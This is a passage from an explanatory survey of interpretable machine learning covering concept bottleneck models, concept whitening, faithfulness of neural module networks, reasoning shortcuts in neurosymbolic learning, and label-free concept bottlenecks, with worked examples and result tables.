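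Koh and colleagues analyse a simplified case that suggests when concepts should help. An image is a list of *d* random numbers, each of *k* concepts is a weighted sum of them plus noise, and the answer is a weighted sum of the concepts plus noise. They compare the excess error of independent and standard training, which is the error beyond what the noise makes unavoidable. As the number of training examples grows, the ratio of the two is at most

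((*k*/*d*)*σ*²_Y + *σ*²_C) / (*σ*²_Y + *σ*²_C),

where *σ*²_Y is the variance of the noise in the answers and *σ*²_C that of the noise in the concepts. With 10 concepts, 1,000 input numbers, an answer noise of 1 and a concept noise of 0.1, the ratio is at most 0.11/1.1, or 0.1. If the concepts are as noisy as the answers, the bound rises to about 0.5. Concepts should therefore help most when there are few of them and their labels are more reliable than the answers. Real networks are not linear, so this is a guide to what to expect and not a guarantee.

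A further experiment tested whether concept training makes a network less dependent on misleading cues. The team cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training images, each species had its own kind of background; all robins might appear against the sky, for example. For the test images, the team reassigned the backgrounds, so the robins might all appear on grassy plains.

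| Training | Species error with changed backgrounds | Concept error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.7% | – |
| Joint | 48.2% | 6.9% |
| Sequential | 49.6% | 7.2% |
| Independent | 48.2% | 7.2% |

The standard network was the most accurate on ordinary photographs but the least accurate here, by over 13 points. Koh and colleagues' explanation is that species share attributes. A forest path may go with just one species, but black wings appear in many species and so against many backgrounds, which makes the background a poor cue for them.

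The protection was only partial. Almost half the answers were wrong, and the concept error was about twice as high as on the ordinary photographs, which suggests that the concept units had learned some background cues too. The result also depends on the choice of concepts, since an attribute found only in species with the same background would offer no protection.

### Correcting a concept

The narrow layer makes interventions simple, at least for the knee model, where the true value can be put straight into the concept unit. Koh and colleagues simulated an expert by taking the true values from the labels. They ranked the concepts by how much correcting each one alone improved the grades on a separate set of x-rays, then corrected them in that order. Correcting two concepts cut the error in the grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

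Independent training gave slightly less accurate grades than sequential or joint training without corrections, but more accurate grades when all ten concepts were corrected. This is because the aggregator works best on the kind of input it was trained on, which is true concepts in independent training and predicted concepts in sequential or joint training.

As a made-up example, suppose the grade is 3 when there is a bone spur and 0 when there is none, and the "bone spur" unit outputs 0.7 for every spur and 0.2 otherwise. Independent training gives the aggregator *f*(*c*) = 3*c*, which produces the correct grades from the true concept values, 0 and 1. Sequential training gives *f*(*ĉ*) = 6(*ĉ* − 0.2), which produces the correct grades from the unit's outputs, 0.2 and 0.7.

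| Training | Spur, uncorrected (0.7) | Spur, corrected (1) | No spur, uncorrected (0.2) | No spur, corrected (0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.1 | 3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Sequential | 3 | 4.8 | 0 | −1.2 |
| True grade | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The real mismatch was milder, and corrections improved the grades after all three kinds of training, except in a joint model with a *λ* of only 0.01 on knees. Its concept units matched their labels so poorly that inserting the true values slightly increased the error, as in the earlier example of the missing bone spur.

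High accuracy before an intervention does not guarantee that corrections will help. When researchers replaced the knee model's three-layer aggregator with a single linear layer, task and concept accuracy stayed about the same, but corrections became less effective. The researchers could not explain why.

Corrections were more complicated for birds. Each unit computes a score, or logit, which can be any number, and the function σ turns it into a probability between 0 and 1. In the sequential and joint models, the aggregator takes the logits, so there is no obvious number to insert for "the wing is red". The team inserted the 95th percentile of the unit's logits on the training images if the attribute was present, and the 5th percentile if it was absent. They also corrected related attributes together, since naming a wing's colour also determines the values of the other wing-colour attributes.

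The gain became large only after several groups of corrections, partly because the team picked the groups at random and many were irrelevant to the bird being classified. The independently trained model again improved most with corrections. A joint model whose aggregator took probabilities instead of logits improved more than the usual joint model, but its error without corrections was higher, at 22.4% compared with 19.9%.

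The bird results probably overstate what an expert could do, because the simulated expert never made a mistake and the "true" attributes were those of the species, not of the individual bird. Correcting enough of them therefore comes close to giving the aggregator the species label. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) repeated the bird experiment in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, and correcting every attribute raised accuracy from 74.3% to 99.8%. These results don't show how real people use such corrections.

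An intervention also changes only the model's estimate of a concept, not the patient's condition. For example, swelling may accompany severe arthritis without causing it. Correcting a "swelling" unit could then make the predicted grade more accurate, even though reducing the swelling would not change the disease.

### Concept whitening

A network can also learn from concept labels without passing its whole computation through named units. In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) transform the activations in one layer so that some of its units correspond to chosen concepts and the rest remain unnamed. The method replaces batch normalisation, a standard step that shifts and scales each unit's activations to have mean 0 and variance 1.

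Batch normalisation leaves the units correlated. If the activations of two units tend to rise and fall together, the points for different images form a long, thin cloud. Two unrelated concepts at the same end of the cloud then lie in nearly the same direction from its centre, so it is hard to tell them apart by direction.

The first step, whitening, makes a layer's activations uncorrelated and gives each a variance of 1. Suppose two normalised units have activations *a* and *b* with a correlation of 0.8. Then (*a* + *b*)/√2 has a variance of 1.8, (*a* − *b*)/√2 has a variance of 0.2, and the two are uncorrelated. Dividing each by the square root of its variance gives both a variance of 1. For a whole layer, the method computes *W*(*z* − *μ*), where *z* is the list of activations, *μ* is their mean, and *W* is the matrix that removes the correlations and equalises the variances.

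The second step rotates the axes. A round cloud stays round when rotated, so many sets of axes are equally valid. Chen and colleagues choose a rotation *Q* that gives pictures of aeroplanes the highest possible average value on the first axis, pictures of beds the highest on the second, and so on, while keeping the axes at right angles. The values along these axes become the activations of the new units.

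The network learns its main task from ordinary training images while the rotation stays fixed. After every 20 batches of these images, the method uses the concept pictures to update only the rotation. The concept pictures therefore never adjust the filters directly, whereas the concept loss in a bottleneck model adjusts every layer up to the concept units. The concept pictures can come from a different collection, so the main training images don't need concept labels.

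A developer can apply the method to an existing network by replacing one batch-normalisation layer and training for one more pass through the data. Chen and colleagues did this with four networks that classify photographs of 365 kinds of places, using three concepts at a time from a set of 80 kinds of objects.

| Network | Original accuracy | With concept whitening |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 53.6% | 53.3% |
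| ResNet-18 | 54.5% | 53.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 54.7% | 54.9% |
| DenseNet-161 | 55.3% | 55.5% |

To measure how well the method separated the concepts, the team divided the similarity of activation directions between pictures of different concepts by the similarity between pictures of the same concept. A ratio of 1 would mean that the activations were as similar across concepts as within one. The average ratio was 0.94 in an ordinary ResNet-18 and 0.35 with concept whitening. Adding a conventional concept loss to the ordinary network lowered it only to 0.85, so a layer can evidently learn to classify concepts while still representing them in similar directions.

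The new axes were also generally better than the directions or single filters found by post-hoc methods at ranking pictures of their own concept above pictures of the other 79 concepts. The team then shuffled the values on one axis between images and measured how much the loss grew. Shuffling the "airplane" axis made airfields much harder to recognise but hardly affected bedrooms. This is evidence of causal faithfulness, meaning that the network uses the axis to recognise places where aeroplanes matter.

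The name of an axis can still be misleading, especially in an early layer, because the method finds the best available axis for a concept even if the layer cannot yet represent that concept. With whitening in the second layer of ResNet-18, the images with the highest values on the "airplane" axis mostly showed white or grey objects on a blue background. The "bed" axis responded to warm colours, and a picture of an orange sunset scored high on it. With whitening in later layers, the same sunset scored lower for "bed" and higher for "airplane", perhaps because aeroplanes usually appear against the sky.

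Concept whitening can also draw attention to features that nobody specified. According to Duke Today's *Accurate Neural Network Computer Vision Without The ‘Black Box’*, a skin-cancer network with a concept whitening layer appeared to have formed a concept of "irregular border", which the image annotators had not recorded. Rudin regarded the missing annotation as a shortcoming of the dataset.

The method has two further limits. It forces every pair of axes to be uncorrelated, which suits unrelated concepts such as "airplane" and "bed" better than related ones such as "airplane" and "sky". Chen and colleagues suggest allowing correlations within groups of related concepts. The unnamed axes can also carry information to the output, so the named concepts explain only part of the answer. The method was still in use in 2025, when *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and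 Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds* applied it to a family of crystals.

### Training practice in 2025 and 2026

Independent, sequential and joint training are still the standard options, but later experiments do not always reproduce the small loss of accuracy that Koh and colleagues found. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026), a bird classifier trained without concepts reached 91.9% accuracy, while joint training with concepts reached 70.8% and independent training 63.9%. On a collection of animal photographs, the corresponding figures were 89.3%, 87.6% and 85.2%. The loss of accuracy from using concepts depends on the images, the network and the details of training.

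Researchers now distinguish soft models, in which the aggregator receives probabilities or other unrounded outputs, from hard models, in which it receives only zeros and ones. The bird results above are for soft models. With hard models, Galliamov and colleagues measured 65.0% accuracy for joint training and 64.4% for independent training, so joint training had a clear advantage only with soft models. The soft joint model also became less accurate partway through a series of corrections. Penalising the amount of information the concept outputs carry about the image removed this dip and raised accuracy to 72.7%.

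Errors in concept labels can greatly reduce accuracy. Park and colleagues randomly flipped some of the bird attribute labels before training. With 10% flipped, accuracy fell by 16.6 percentage points, and with 40% flipped, it fell from 74.3% to 4.0%. Correcting every concept afterwards raised the accuracy of the model trained with 40% flipped to only 53.1%, because the aggregator had also learned from the faulty concepts. Wrong species labels reduced accuracy much less.

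Other changes aim to make corrections more useful. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) recommends sequential training as a compromise, because the aggregator learns from the kind of input it will normally receive and the task loss cannot reshape the concepts. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, keeps joint training but adds a third loss that trains the aggregator on true concepts as well as predicted ones. This addresses the mismatch that had made jointly trained models respond less well to corrections.

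The same model also lets one correction update other concepts. It learns typical combinations of concepts, such as "black all over", and estimates how likely each is for a given image. Suppose two combinations are equally likely, one in which a black crown and a black throat each have a probability of 0.9, and another in which each has a probability of 0.1. The probability of a black throat is then 0.5. If a user confirms that the crown is black, the first combination becomes nine times as likely as the second, and the probability of a black throat rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

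On birds, five corrections raised this model's accuracy to 96.9%, compared with 76.8% for a hard model that treats the concepts separately. Users corrected the most uncertain concepts first for both models. However, the throat prediction depends partly on what usually accompanies a black crown, which could mislead a user looking at an unusual bird.

The choice of which concepts to correct also makes a large difference. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a selection method that halves the error after 12 corrections on average, compared with 43 when the choice is random. Some developers simulate corrections during training so the network learns to respond to them.

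The biggest change is that many developers no longer train the whole of *g*. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) describes the now common practice of keeping a large pretrained image network unchanged and training one linear layer to turn its features into concept scores. A second linear layer turns the scores into an answer. Models that match images with text supply the concept labels, which reduces annotation work but introduces accuracy problems.

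Two linear layers in a row can defeat the purpose of the design. If the first multiplies the features by a matrix *W*₁ and the second multiplies the result by *W*₂, together they multiply the features by the single matrix *W*₂*W*₁, just as tripling a number and then doubling it multiplies it by six. The network can then work as an ordinary linear classifier, whatever the concepts are called. Tapli and colleagues found that such models stayed above 85% accuracy on 100 kinds of objects even when the "concepts" were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law.

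They fix this by putting a non-linear step inside the concept layer, which prevents the two multiplications from merging and makes accuracy depend on whether the concepts suit the images. The step lowers accuracy, so to recover some of it they also train the aggregator to imitate the scores of a classifier that uses the image features directly. Koh and colleagues' 2020 bottleneck models did not have the merging problem, because many trained non-linear layers produced their concepts.

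## Do modules learn their intended roles when only the final answer is supervised?

The concept units in the last section learned from labels for the concepts in each image. Many modular networks have no such labels. Their designers decide what each module is for and how the modules connect, then train the whole network on final answers alone. A module can then learn to do something other than its intended job without making the answers worse.

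### Programs made of modules

Neural module networks, which are built from reusable operations such as "find", are the best-known networks of this kind. *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) builds on the fact that questions share parts. "Where is the dog?" overlaps with both "what color is the dog?" and "where is the cat?", so one module for recognising dogs can serve many questions. The method splits each question into its parts, assembles the matching modules into a network, and trains all the modules jointly on many questions.

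The survey *Visual Question Answering* (2016) uses the example "Is there a red shape above a circle?" One module marks the red shapes and another marks the circles. A third shifts the circle marks to the area above the circles, a fourth keeps only the places where the two sets of marks overlap, and a fifth checks whether any marks remain. In the original design, a language parser selected the modules, separately from their training. The newer survey *Visual question answering* (2025) describes later versions that learned to select modules by reinforcement learning, which favours choices that lead to right answers.

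Researchers write the assembled network as a program. To check the sentence "All the dogs are black", the network runs `equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`. It finds the dogs and counts them, keeps the black ones and counts those, then checks whether the two counts are equal.

The program looks like an explanation of the answer, but the task loss depends only on the answer. Suppose a picture shows three dogs, two of them black, and the network has to count the black dogs:

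| | `find[dogs]` | `filter[black]` | `count` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended behaviour | All three dogs | The two black dogs | 2 |
| Collapsed behaviour | The two black dogs | The same two dogs | 2 |

Both rows end in the right answer, so training on this picture does not favour the intended behaviour. With the collapsed behaviour, anyone reading the program would wrongly conclude that the network had found two dogs. A developer tracing an error would not know which module to repair.

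### Checking the modules one by one

Researchers used to judge modules mostly by looking at a few outputs, although for stack neural module networks, people also rated how clear the reasoning was. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) instead compared module outputs with correct outputs marked by hand, and called the agreement module-wise faithfulness. This is a kind of semantic faithfulness, because it measures whether a name such as `find[dogs]` correctly describes what the module returns.

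Their image examples came from NLVR2, a dataset in which the task is to decide whether a sentence about two photographs is true. An object detector first proposes boxes around possible objects. LXMERT, a pretrained network for images and text, then computes features for each box, and each module gives every box a probability. Experts drew the correct boxes for 536 examples. The team also supplied the correct programs, so that wrong outputs could not be due to misread sentences.

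A module selects a box if it gives the box a probability above 0.5. The selection is correct if the area the box shares with a hand-drawn one is more than half of the area they cover together. As with the bird attributes, the score is F1, which combines the share of selections that are correct with the share of objects found, and stays close to the lower of the two. If `find[dogs]` selects ten boxes to catch both dogs, only 20% of its selections are correct, so its F1 is 0.33 even though it found every dog. The team computed F1 for each example and averaged the results. The highest possible average was 0.89, because the detector had proposed no suitable box for some objects.

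For text, they used DROP, a dataset of questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic over a passage. Each module spreads a total probability of 1 over the words of the passage. The team marked the correct stretches of text for 215 questions. The score is the sum of −log *p* over the marked stretches, where *p* is the total probability that falls on a stretch, so lower is better. The best possible score is 0 when there is one correct stretch, but 3.30 when there are three, because the module can do no better than give each a probability of 1/3. The scores are therefore useful for comparing models on the same questions, but are hard to interpret on their own.

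| Image network | Accuracy | Faithfulness (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| LXMERT without modules | 71.7% | – |
| Flexible counting module | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Counting by plain addition | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Restricted counting module | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Restricted counting, other words hidden | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Restricted counting, `find` and `filter` pretrained | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Restricted counting, both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

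The network with the flexible counting module was almost as accurate as LXMERT, but its modules hardly ever produced the outputs their names describe. The most faithful version was 2.5 points less accurate, and its faithfulness score was still only about half the maximum achievable.

Some of the shortfall comes from the objects rather than the modules' roles. `find[dogs]` scored 0.71 on average, while safety pins, which are rare in the data, scored 0.05. Things like water and grass are hard to draw a box around. `relocate`, the lowest-scoring type of module, deals with small things such as tongues and spots, which cover 7% of the image on average, compared with 19% for `find`.

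### Why modules do each other's work

Subramanian and colleagues trace the unfaithful outputs to three causes, one of which is a counting module powerful enough to do the other modules' jobs. The flexible version of this module weights the features of each box by its probability, adds them up and passes the result through a small network. Since the features describe what is in the boxes, this network can learn to recognise the objects itself, and `find` then gets little useful feedback. In one example, `find` gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, yet the count of three was correct.

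A counting module that simply adds the probabilities has nothing to learn. If two dogs have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the count is 1.7, and the gradient pushes `find` to raise both. But two overlapping boxes around the same dog count as two dogs, and twenty boxes with a probability of 0.05 each add up to one object. The restricted module, which has fewer than 300 parameters, learns to ignore overlapping and improbable boxes but has no access to their features.

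Another cause is that networks like LXMERT represent each word with a list of numbers that also reflects the words around it. In "red car", the representation of "car" may include the redness, so `find[car]` can learn to find only red cars, which leaves nothing for `filter[red]` to remove. One trained module selected no llamas in a picture full of them, presumably because the sentence was about llamas eating and these were not. The remedy is to blank out all the words that don't belong to the module's own step. With this change the module found the llamas, but when used alone the change lowered accuracy by 2.3 points.

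The third cause is that training includes no signal for what each module should return. The team therefore pretrained `find` and `filter` on a different collection of images with marked objects, using questions such as "Are there any red cars?" This improved faithfulness without reducing accuracy, and it worked best when combined with the hidden words.

On text, supervising module outputs helped even more clearly. Although the network had already learned from correct programs for 4,000 questions, its faithfulness score was 11.2 (lower is better). Simple rules extracted labels from the passages for the modules that find numbers and dates, and adding these labels improved the score to 6.5. Answer F1 also rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. Scores improved even for modules without labels of their own, from 13.7 to 7.6 for `find` and from 16.9 to 10.7 for `filter`.

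The text experiments also included a module that predicts the answer directly from the passage, bypassing all the others. In networks trained without correct programs, removing it improved faithfulness from 9.5 to 6.9 (lower is better) but reduced the answer score from 63.5 to 60.8. Leaving out a needed operation might also make modules less faithful. Without a module for picking the largest number, for example, `find[touchdown]` would have to return only the longest touchdown. The evidence for this is less clear, because a network without sorting and comparison modules scored 8.4 on faithfulness, worse than the 6.5 with supervised outputs but better than the 11.2 without that supervision.

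On images, the least faithful network tended to do best on new combinations. The team tested programs longer than any in training, programs with more filters, and programs that combined two operations that had never occurred together. But on text, when they trained on questions about maximums and "greater than" and tested on minimums and "less than", supervising the module outputs raised the answer score from 32.3 to 78.3.

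The text result may have occurred because a `find` module that has learned to return the longest touchdown is useless for a question about the shortest. The image result is weaker evidence against faithfulness than it looks, because even the most faithful image network had modules that were often wrong.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

Restricting the counting module helped because it could no longer compensate for the other modules. But modules can still learn the wrong concepts when the aggregator is a fixed rule. Neurosymbolic systems often use such a rule. A network detects concepts, logical rules turn them into an answer, and only the answer is supervised.

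*Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) shows that if the rules allow wrong concepts to produce the right answer, maximising accuracy is not enough to distinguish right concepts from wrong ones. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) define a reasoning shortcut as a set of learned concepts that fits the training answers as well as possible but does not match the true concepts.

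Modules can misread their inputs and still produce the correct final answer. Suppose two modules each read one handwritten bit, and a fixed rule returns the XOR of their outputs, which is 1 if the outputs differ and 0 if they are the same. If both modules swap 0 and 1, they output 1 − *a* and 1 − *b* for true bits *a* and *b*. These outputs differ exactly when *a* and *b* differ, so the XOR is unchanged.

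| True bits | Right answer | Swapped outputs | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Every answer is right and every concept is wrong. More data cannot help, because the table already contains all the possible cases.

This is the only shortcut if each module receives only its own bit. The right answer changes whenever one bit changes, so a module that always returned the same value would cause errors. Each module must therefore either copy its bit or swap it. If only one module swapped its bit, every answer would be wrong, so either both copy or both swap.

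A single module that reads both bits together has more ways to get every answer right. It can map each of 00 and 11 to either 00 or 11, and each of 01 and 10 to either 01 or 10. That makes 2⁴ = 16 possible mappings, and 15 of them are shortcuts.

The explanations of such a network are causally faithful, since the answer depends on the outputs exactly as the rule prescribes, but they are not semantically faithful. Interventions can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. For example, if the true bits are 0 and 1, the swapped outputs are 1 and 0, and the answer is 1, which is correct. If a user then corrects the first output to 0, both outputs are 0 and the answer becomes wrong.

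Marconato and colleagues give the example of a car that must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. If its network classifies pedestrians as red lights, the car will still stop every time. But if developers reuse the network's concept modules in an ambulance that is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may drive into pedestrians.

A network can also satisfy a rule without learning anything from it. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) points out that a network can satisfy the rule "if P, then Q" by never detecting P. This is mainly a danger when few examples are labelled and the rules provide most of the supervision.

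### When the answers determine the concepts

Marconato and colleagues count the possible shortcuts for a given task. Let *g* be the list of true concepts for an input, *β* the rule that turns concepts into an answer, and *α* a function that says which list the network outputs for each *g*. The network answers every training example correctly if

*β*(*α*(*g*)) = *β*(*g*) for every *g* in the training data.

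The number of shortcuts is the number of functions *α* that satisfy this condition, minus one for the intended function *α*(*g*) = *g*. The count assumes that the input shows its concepts unambiguously and that the concepts determine the answer. It covers only networks that assign exactly one list to each *g*.

The four ways to reduce the number of shortcuts are to change the rule, add training examples, restrict which functions the network can learn, or add a further requirement to the loss. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the choice of rule with two yes/no concepts. If the answer is 2*c*₁ + *c*₂, each of the four combinations gives a different answer, so there are no shortcuts. If the answer is "*c*₁ or *c*₂", three combinations give the same answer, so the network can confuse them without getting the answer wrong.

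The choice of training examples affects whether a network can misread digits and still add them correctly. Suppose a network learns to add handwritten digits from only two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Adding the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 rules out every such misreading. The network must read 5 correctly to get 5 + 5 = 10. Once 5 is known, 4 + 5 = 9 determines 4 and 5 + 3 = 8 determines 3, and then 3 + 2 = 5 determines 2.

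If the count is zero and the aggregator meets one further condition, a network with perfect answers must have learned the right concepts. The condition is that the aggregator must not become more certain of its answer when probability is spread over concept lists that lead to different answers. Standard probabilistic rules meet this condition.

Real networks make some errors, so it also matters whether a small error in the answers guarantees a small error in the concepts. The overview describes a result by Wang and colleagues for networks that apply the same module separately to each of *k* items. It applies to tasks where *k* copies of one item always give a different answer from *k* copies of a different item. Addition meets this condition, since 0 + 0 and 1 + 1 differ, but XOR does not, since it gives 0 for both pairs. For tasks that meet it, the concept error is at most a constant times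 the *k*-th root of the answer error. With two items, an answer error of 1% therefore limits the concept error to 10% times that constant.

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, consider a simpler test of whether the rules fix the concepts, which is to check that swapping any two concept values breaks a rule. They prove that passing this test is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose three outputs stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the rules only require each output to be one more than the previous one, counting 2 + 1 as 0. Swapping any two values breaks a rule, but the rules still don't fix the concepts, because 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1 satisfy them as well as 0, 1, 2 does.

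They also wrote a program that searches for alternative readings. The problem is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, but the search took under a second on all eight benchmark tasks. For two-digit XOR, it found exactly one shortcut, and specifying the correct value of one output removed it. A driving task called BDD-OIA had at least 10,000 shortcuts, and the repair had to specify the correct values of all 21 outputs. On a second driving task, neither of two repair methods succeeded within 100 steps. But the team described the driving tasks with only a handful of artificial examples, and a full training set might rule out many of these shortcuts.

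### How well the remedies work

Processing each item separately is the easiest remedy where it applies. Marconato and colleagues tested it in 2023 on the XOR of three bits and on sums of two handwritten digits, with every combination in the training data. They used three neurosymbolic methods and looked only at networks whose answers were almost always correct. None of the networks that processed items separately had learned shortcuts, compared with all of the other XOR networks and between 83% and 100% of the other addition networks.

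The success on XOR depends on the number of bits. If the same module reads all three bits, swapping 0 and 1 flips all of them and reverses the answer, so training rules the swap out. With two bits, the swap would leave the answer unchanged, so training would not rule it out. Separate processing also requires an input that splits neatly into objects, such as a pair of digits rather than a street scene.

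Separate processing was not enough when the training data left out some combinations of digits. In a harder version of the addition task, the networks saw only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. A network can then read even digits as odd ones and still get the sums right, for example by reading 4 + 8 as 5 + 7. The table shows the F1 score for the concepts, in percent, with different remedies added to separate processing. Of the three methods, DeepProbLog uses the rule to compute the answer from concept probabilities, the semantic loss penalises predictions that break the rule, and logic tensor networks apply the rule using degrees of truth.

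| Added remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic tensor networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy and concept labels | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

Without any of these remedies, the F1 score for the answers was between 85% and 99%, even though the concepts were almost entirely wrong. Reconstruction trains the network to redraw the input from its concepts and some features for handwriting style. This discourages it from merging two digits into one concept, but not from swapping them. The entropy term encourages the network to use all the concept values about equally often, which also allows swaps. The remedies worked much better in combination, but no combination worked for all three methods.

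Training on two tasks at once was more reliable. On a small set of digit pairs, DeepProbLog's concept score was 0% when it learned only sums, 37.6% when it learned only products, and 99.8% when it learned both. The other two methods also reached at least 98% when trained on both tasks. A sum of 5 and a product of 6 leave only the digits 2 and 3, in some order. If the same 2 also appears in a pair with a 4, that pair's sum and product determine which digit is the 2. But few practical problems have a second set of answers that fits the concepts so well.

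On BDD-OIA, a dataset of real traffic photographs, DeepProbLog scored 71.4% on the car's actions and 39.4% on the 21 concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5% but lowered the action score to 68.2%. Some of the labels were poor. Many scenes that called for a left turn had the concepts needed for it marked as absent.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use far fewer labels. Their network turns each input into a point, and each concept has a prototype, the average point of its labelled examples. The probability of a concept is proportional to e^(−*d*²), where *d* is the distance from the input's point to the prototype. With two concepts at squared distances of 1 and 3, the nearer one gets a probability of 0.88. An update that makes an answer fit the rule therefore also depends on which labelled examples the input resembles.

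With one labelled example per concept, the concept score of DeepProbLog rose from 4% to 96% on the task with even and odd digits, and from 25% to 94% on a task with geometric patterns. The theory behind the prototype method assumes that inputs form separate clusters by concept, which is plausible for digits but less so for street scenes. Andolfi and Giunchiglia also report better concepts on BDD-OIA, but the 2025 overview by Marconato and colleagues lists it as a task where prototypes do not prevent all shortcuts.

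If some shortcuts remain, a network can still indicate which concepts are uncertain. When the XOR of two bits is 1, for example, it should give the readings (0, 1) and (1, 0) a probability of 0.5 each. Many networks cannot do this because they compute the probability of each concept separately. If they give each bit a 0.5 probability of being 1, all four readings get a probability of 0.25, including (0, 0) and (1, 1), which lead to the wrong answer. Training therefore pushes these networks towards certainty about one reading, which may be the wrong one.

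A method called bears trains several networks, typically five to ten, and encourages them to learn different shortcuts. Their predictions match on the concepts that the final answers determine and differ on the others, so developers can focus their labelling on those others. A 2026 method, NeSyDM, does as well or better with a single network that fills in the concepts step by step, so that each can depend on the ones before it.

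A learned aggregator makes the problem worse. With a fixed XOR rule, the answers stay right only if both modules swap their bits or neither does. If the aggregator can learn its own rule, one module can swap alone, and the aggregator can compensate by returning 1 when the outputs are the same. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato et al., 2025) extends the theory to such models, including concept bottleneck models with few or no concept labels. It reports that existing methods often failed to meet the conditions for learning the right concepts and the right rule, even with several remedies combined. Even when concept labels correct the modules, the aggregator can still learn a wrong rule for combinations of concepts that never occur in training.

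The most direct way to keep modules from learning the wrong concepts is to label every concept, though this does not prevent leakage. In the worst case, ruling out every shortcut requires labels for every combination of concepts, and 21 yes/no concepts have more than two million combinations.

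## Where do concepts and their labels come from?

Labelling every concept is laborious because a dataset needs one label per concept for every image. *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes these labels as tedious to obtain. The bird collection, with 312 attributes per photograph, needed almost 3.7 million.

Labelling classes instead of images takes much less work. A table of 200 species and 112 attributes has 22,400 entries, however many photographs there are. But, as described earlier, such a table gives the wrong labels for hidden parts and for birds that look unlike the rest of their species. These errors are systematic, so adding more photographs doesn't remove them.

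Random errors are easier to counter. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) replaces the usual concept loss with one adapted from preference-learning methods. When the researchers flipped 10% to 40% of the concept labels at random, models trained with the new loss were much more resistant to the errors.

Most datasets have no concept labels. Since 2022, researchers have tried to make up for this with labels from other datasets, concept lists written by language models, and networks that match images with text.

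### Concepts borrowed from other images

In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) convert a trained network into a concept bottleneck model without retraining it. To add the concept "stripes", they record the network's activations on 50 pairs of images with and without stripes. The images may come from an unrelated dataset. A support vector machine then finds the flat boundary between the two sets of activations, and the concept's vector *v* is the direction perpendicular to that boundary.

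For a new image with activations *a*, the concept score is (*a*·*v*)/(*v*·*v*). If *a* is (3, 4) and *v* is (2, 0), the score is 6/4, or 1.5. A linear aggregator with mostly zero weights computes the answer from these scores. Finding the direction is the same as fitting a probe, but unlike a probe, this method replaces the network's answer with one that depends only on the concept scores.

One of their networks classified skin lesions as benign or malignant using eight concepts from a separate collection, including "blue-whitish veil", a sign of melanoma. The probability that the model ranked a malignant lesion above a benign one was 0.947, compared with 0.963 for the original network. On a second skin collection, it fell from 0.821 to 0.736, a larger loss than the paper's statement that the models "match" suggests. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, using 170 borrowed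 concepts reduced accuracy from 70.1% to 52.0%.

If a concept has no labelled images, its name can be used instead. CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, turns pictures and phrases into lists of numbers that are similar when the picture and phrase match. The list for "stripes" can therefore serve as that concept's vector, provided the image network is CLIP itself. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took 527 concepts for CIFAR-100 from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts, and accuracy rose to 60.0%. They warn that CLIP is less reliable for specialised concepts such as blue-whitish veils.

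### Label-free concept bottleneck models

In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023) automated the whole process for any image network. They first ask the language model GPT-3 for the most important features for recognising each class, the things most commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They ask each question twice and pool the answers.

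Several filters then shorten the list to make the explanations readable and the network smaller. They remove phrases longer than 30 characters, near-duplicates of other concepts, and phrases too similar to a class name, because the concept "cat" would not explain why an image was classified as a cat. They also remove concepts to which CLIP responds only weakly on the training images. The filters hardly affect accuracy. For ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, they cut about 9,000 proposals to about 4,500.

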